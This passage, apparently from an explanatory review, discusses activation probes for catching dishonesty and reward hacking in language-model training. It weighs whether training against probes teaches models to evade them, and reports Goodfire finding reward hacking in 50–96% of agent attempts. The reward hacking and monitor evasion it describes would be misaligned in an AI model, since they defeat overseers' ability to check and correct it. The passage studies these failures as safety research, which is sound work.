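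Supporters of training with probes reply that ordinary training has the same weakness. Human ratings reward responses that look good, and a model can learn to look good without being honest. Libon and colleagues argue that a signal from inside the model could make superficial compliance harder, and present their results as evidence against a blanket ban. Probes can also save human effort. In Cundy and Gleave's scheme, the detector sends only suspicious answers to more careful and expensive reviewers. Cundy and Gleave still recommend keeping another monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted.

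The two sides disagree mainly about how hard honest behaviour is to learn compared with evasion. If the honest solution is easy to learn, a fairly weak probe may be enough to make the model learn it, but if the task is nearly impossible without cheating, training will keep pushing the model towards outputs that the probe misses. This is why easier problems helped in Wong and colleagues' experiments.

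Developers can also use a probe to monitor a training run without including the probe's score in the reward. Goodfire built probes for reward hacking from simple synthetic code examples, by taking the difference between average activations. Across three open models and three benchmarks for AI agents, Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts. The probes also detected cases that language models missed when reading the chain of thought. Goodfire proposes using the probes to decide when to pause a run, then finding and repairing broken or impossible tasks before training continues. It tested the probes on finished models and is still studying how well these interventions work.

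Repairing a task removes the reward for cheating, so the model gains nothing by hiding it. The probe's scores also influence training far less often. In Wong and colleagues' programming runs, the monitor scored 256 outputs at each of 400 steps, about 100,000 in total, and each score could affect the reward. A developer who paused a run 20 times would act on the probe only 20 times. Some pressure to evade the probe remains if developers restart training repeatedly and keep the run with the fewest alarms, because that choice favours both models that don't cheat and models whose cheating the probe misses.
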